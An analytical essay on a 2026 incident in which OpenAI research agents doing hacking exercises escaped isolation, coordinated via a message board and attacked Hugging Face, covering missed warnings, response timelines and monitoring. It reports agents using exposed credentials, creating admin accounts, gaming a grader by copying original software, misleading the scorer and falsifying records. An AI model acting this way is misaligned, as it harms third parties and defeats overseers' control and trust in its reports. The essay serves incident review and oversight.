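OpenAI later identified several conditions that had made the attack more likely, including unsolved tasks, long effort and bad habits that the agents had picked up in training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the research model's training runs, as did serious kinds of unauthorised messaging, such as sharing data with other agents. Training reinforced some of these habits because graders rewarded the result. For example, one agent was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score.

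OpenAI could not have used these training trends in a forecast, because it measured them only after the attack, when it searched millions of past runs for this kind of behaviour. Different people did know other relevant facts beforehand. ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break in the intended way. OpenAI's researchers knew they had trained the model to keep trying. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. Someone with all three facts could reasonably have expected persistent agents with impossible tasks to look for help outside the rules.

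In May, an agent in training had already searched Hugging Face using a login credential that somebody had left exposed, after it could not find a file it needed. A forecaster who knew about this might have named the company as a possible target.

A forecast of this kind would have covered a whole class of runs, which was all OpenAI needed to postpone the tests. It probably would not have included the agents' motive. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had been able to work out the answers within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI's version made no such check. A forecaster could have foreseen the attack for the right reason only by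 predicting that this mistaken belief would spread among hundreds of agents.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that her first idea of what had happened was fundamentally wrong, even though she had read OpenAI's first statement. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group and went to great lengths to alter the records of their work. Cotra studies AI risk professionally and already knew about the attack, yet she could not guess its main features, so it is hard to believe that anyone could have predicted them in June.

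### Three chances to stop before the attack

OpenAI did not need to predict any of this to stop the agents, because they had already broken out of their isolation. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By then OpenAI had had three opportunities to act:

| When | What people noticed | What OpenAI did | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was | About six weeks |
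| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | Two weeks |
| 5 July | The software store had failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement | Six days |

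The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so what they had already done justified stopping them, whatever they did next. Stopping them would also have been cheap. Suppose a needless pause would have cost $50,000 in wasted computing and delay, and a successful attack on another company $10 million. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above about 0.5%.

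The staff may have reasonably mistaken the alert for a test working as intended, since agents doing hacking exercises routinely issue suspicious commands. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's technical report contains no reasoning from its employees and almost no verbatim reasoning from the models.

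The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders in charge on 5 July. Those leaders treated the outage as a break-in through faulty software. They had staff close the known security holes and report the main flaw to the software's maker, and OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July.

OpenAI fixed its software and then ran a model with the same tendencies on the same tasks, and the repairs failed within a day. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06. Rebuilding the store had erased the old messages but had not changed the model's weights. The research model had been in training while agents had a message board and internet access, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of using such channels.

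Even after the attack, OpenAI still thought of the problem mainly as one of security. In September, it acknowledged this in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* and attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It said the attack was still the most severe activity of its kind it had found.

### How Hugging Face ended the attack

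Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems on 13 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI-assisted monitor picked out the intrusion from the usual noise. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. None of this required any agent's cooperation. Some of the remaining agents found that their credentials no longer worked and reported this on the message board.

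Safeguards on other companies' models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours. They say this work would usually take days.

The attack had weakened before Hugging Face cut the agents off. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis classed as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but do not know what it was. This unexplained event may have limited the attack as much as any decision at OpenAI did.

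People had more time to respond than the number of actions suggests. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, based on the company's start and end times as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

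The agents acted too fast for a person to review every action, but a team could have prevented most of the damage by noticing the first data theft and responding within an hour. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and did not run their own commands there until 16:07. They then took almost 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

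Some of OpenAI's agents were still running six days after Hugging Face shut them out, and had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

By 14:43 the agents had read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. At 15:59 they took control of one of the machines that ran their test environment, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, an agent completed its exercise.

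Responders began to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert. All of that time went on working out what the alert meant and deciding what to do, and none on halting the agents. The alert arrived just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may explain part of the delay. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 900 actions in that time.

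OpenAI took even longer to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found while investigating the alert. They learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that by then a week had passed since the break-in.

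A faster stop on 19 July could not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there was already over. OpenAI stopped these tests for good almost eight weeks after the first sign, in late May, that anyone there had noticed.

### Ten days to reach every copy

On 20 July, after the runs had been stopped, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from restarting anywhere in the company. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

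The clean-up was necessary because agents could use what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier attacks in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. Halting every agent involved in the first attack would not have prevented this.

By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) with the research model and any models derived from it. It then found that one more checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, was still in light use. It shut this down on 29 July, ten days after the alert and six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

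OpenAI has not linked the last checkpoint to any harm, and a lightly used copy may have posed little danger. But the company overlooked a copy under conditions as favourable as anyone could expect. It owned the weights, had never released them, controlled the computers and had every reason to act quickly.

### What an earlier warning would have been worth

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning as well as their actions. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

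The estimate is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to mislead the automated scorer about their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning. A model that wrote less openly about cheating would be harder to catch this way.

The estimate also benefits from hindsight. When OpenAI searched its past runs, it improved its monitors using what it had learned about this incident, so they should do well on it. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms the present system would have raised in the same period. There could have been many, because tens of thousands of agents were practising hacking.

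An extra day's warning would also have helped only if somebody acted on it, and the alert on 27 June had already given OpenAI two weeks' warning. OpenAI's new response rules deal more directly with the failure to act on warnings. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes from the page to show that the alarm is false or pause the activity.

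In June, the responders confirmed that the agents' activity was real and still let the test continue. The new rule requires a pause if staff are uncertain, and presumably also if they confirm a breach of a security boundary. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 160 actions in the hour that the two time limits allow, less than 1% of that attack's total. However, the rule applies only to alerts classed as severe, and it is not clear how OpenAI's systems would have classed the June alert.

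OpenAI is also deciding who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. That might have made a difference on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests even though the people in charge did not know how the agents had been behaving. It now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour.

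In the longer term, the company wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. The July attack does not strongly support this, because it unfolded over hours and a prompt human decision would have been fast enough, unlike at PocketOS.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

The agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. In later tests, restoring the production set-up reduced a similar tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

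The incident is much better evidence about research environments. Developers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they often run these tests on their newest models, whose behavior they know least. The absence of customers is not a reason to monitor such tests less closely.

The outside inquiry confirms only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. Everything public about the missed chances in May and June, and about the slow response on 19 July, therefore comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent such embarrassing details, but it may have left others out.

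The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and they could not run the research model. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the records also contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right, because the investigators could check the messages against the records of the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

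Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European regulators could open formal investigations as early as December, and that these could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. If investigators get access to OpenAI's internal messages, they might find out why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.
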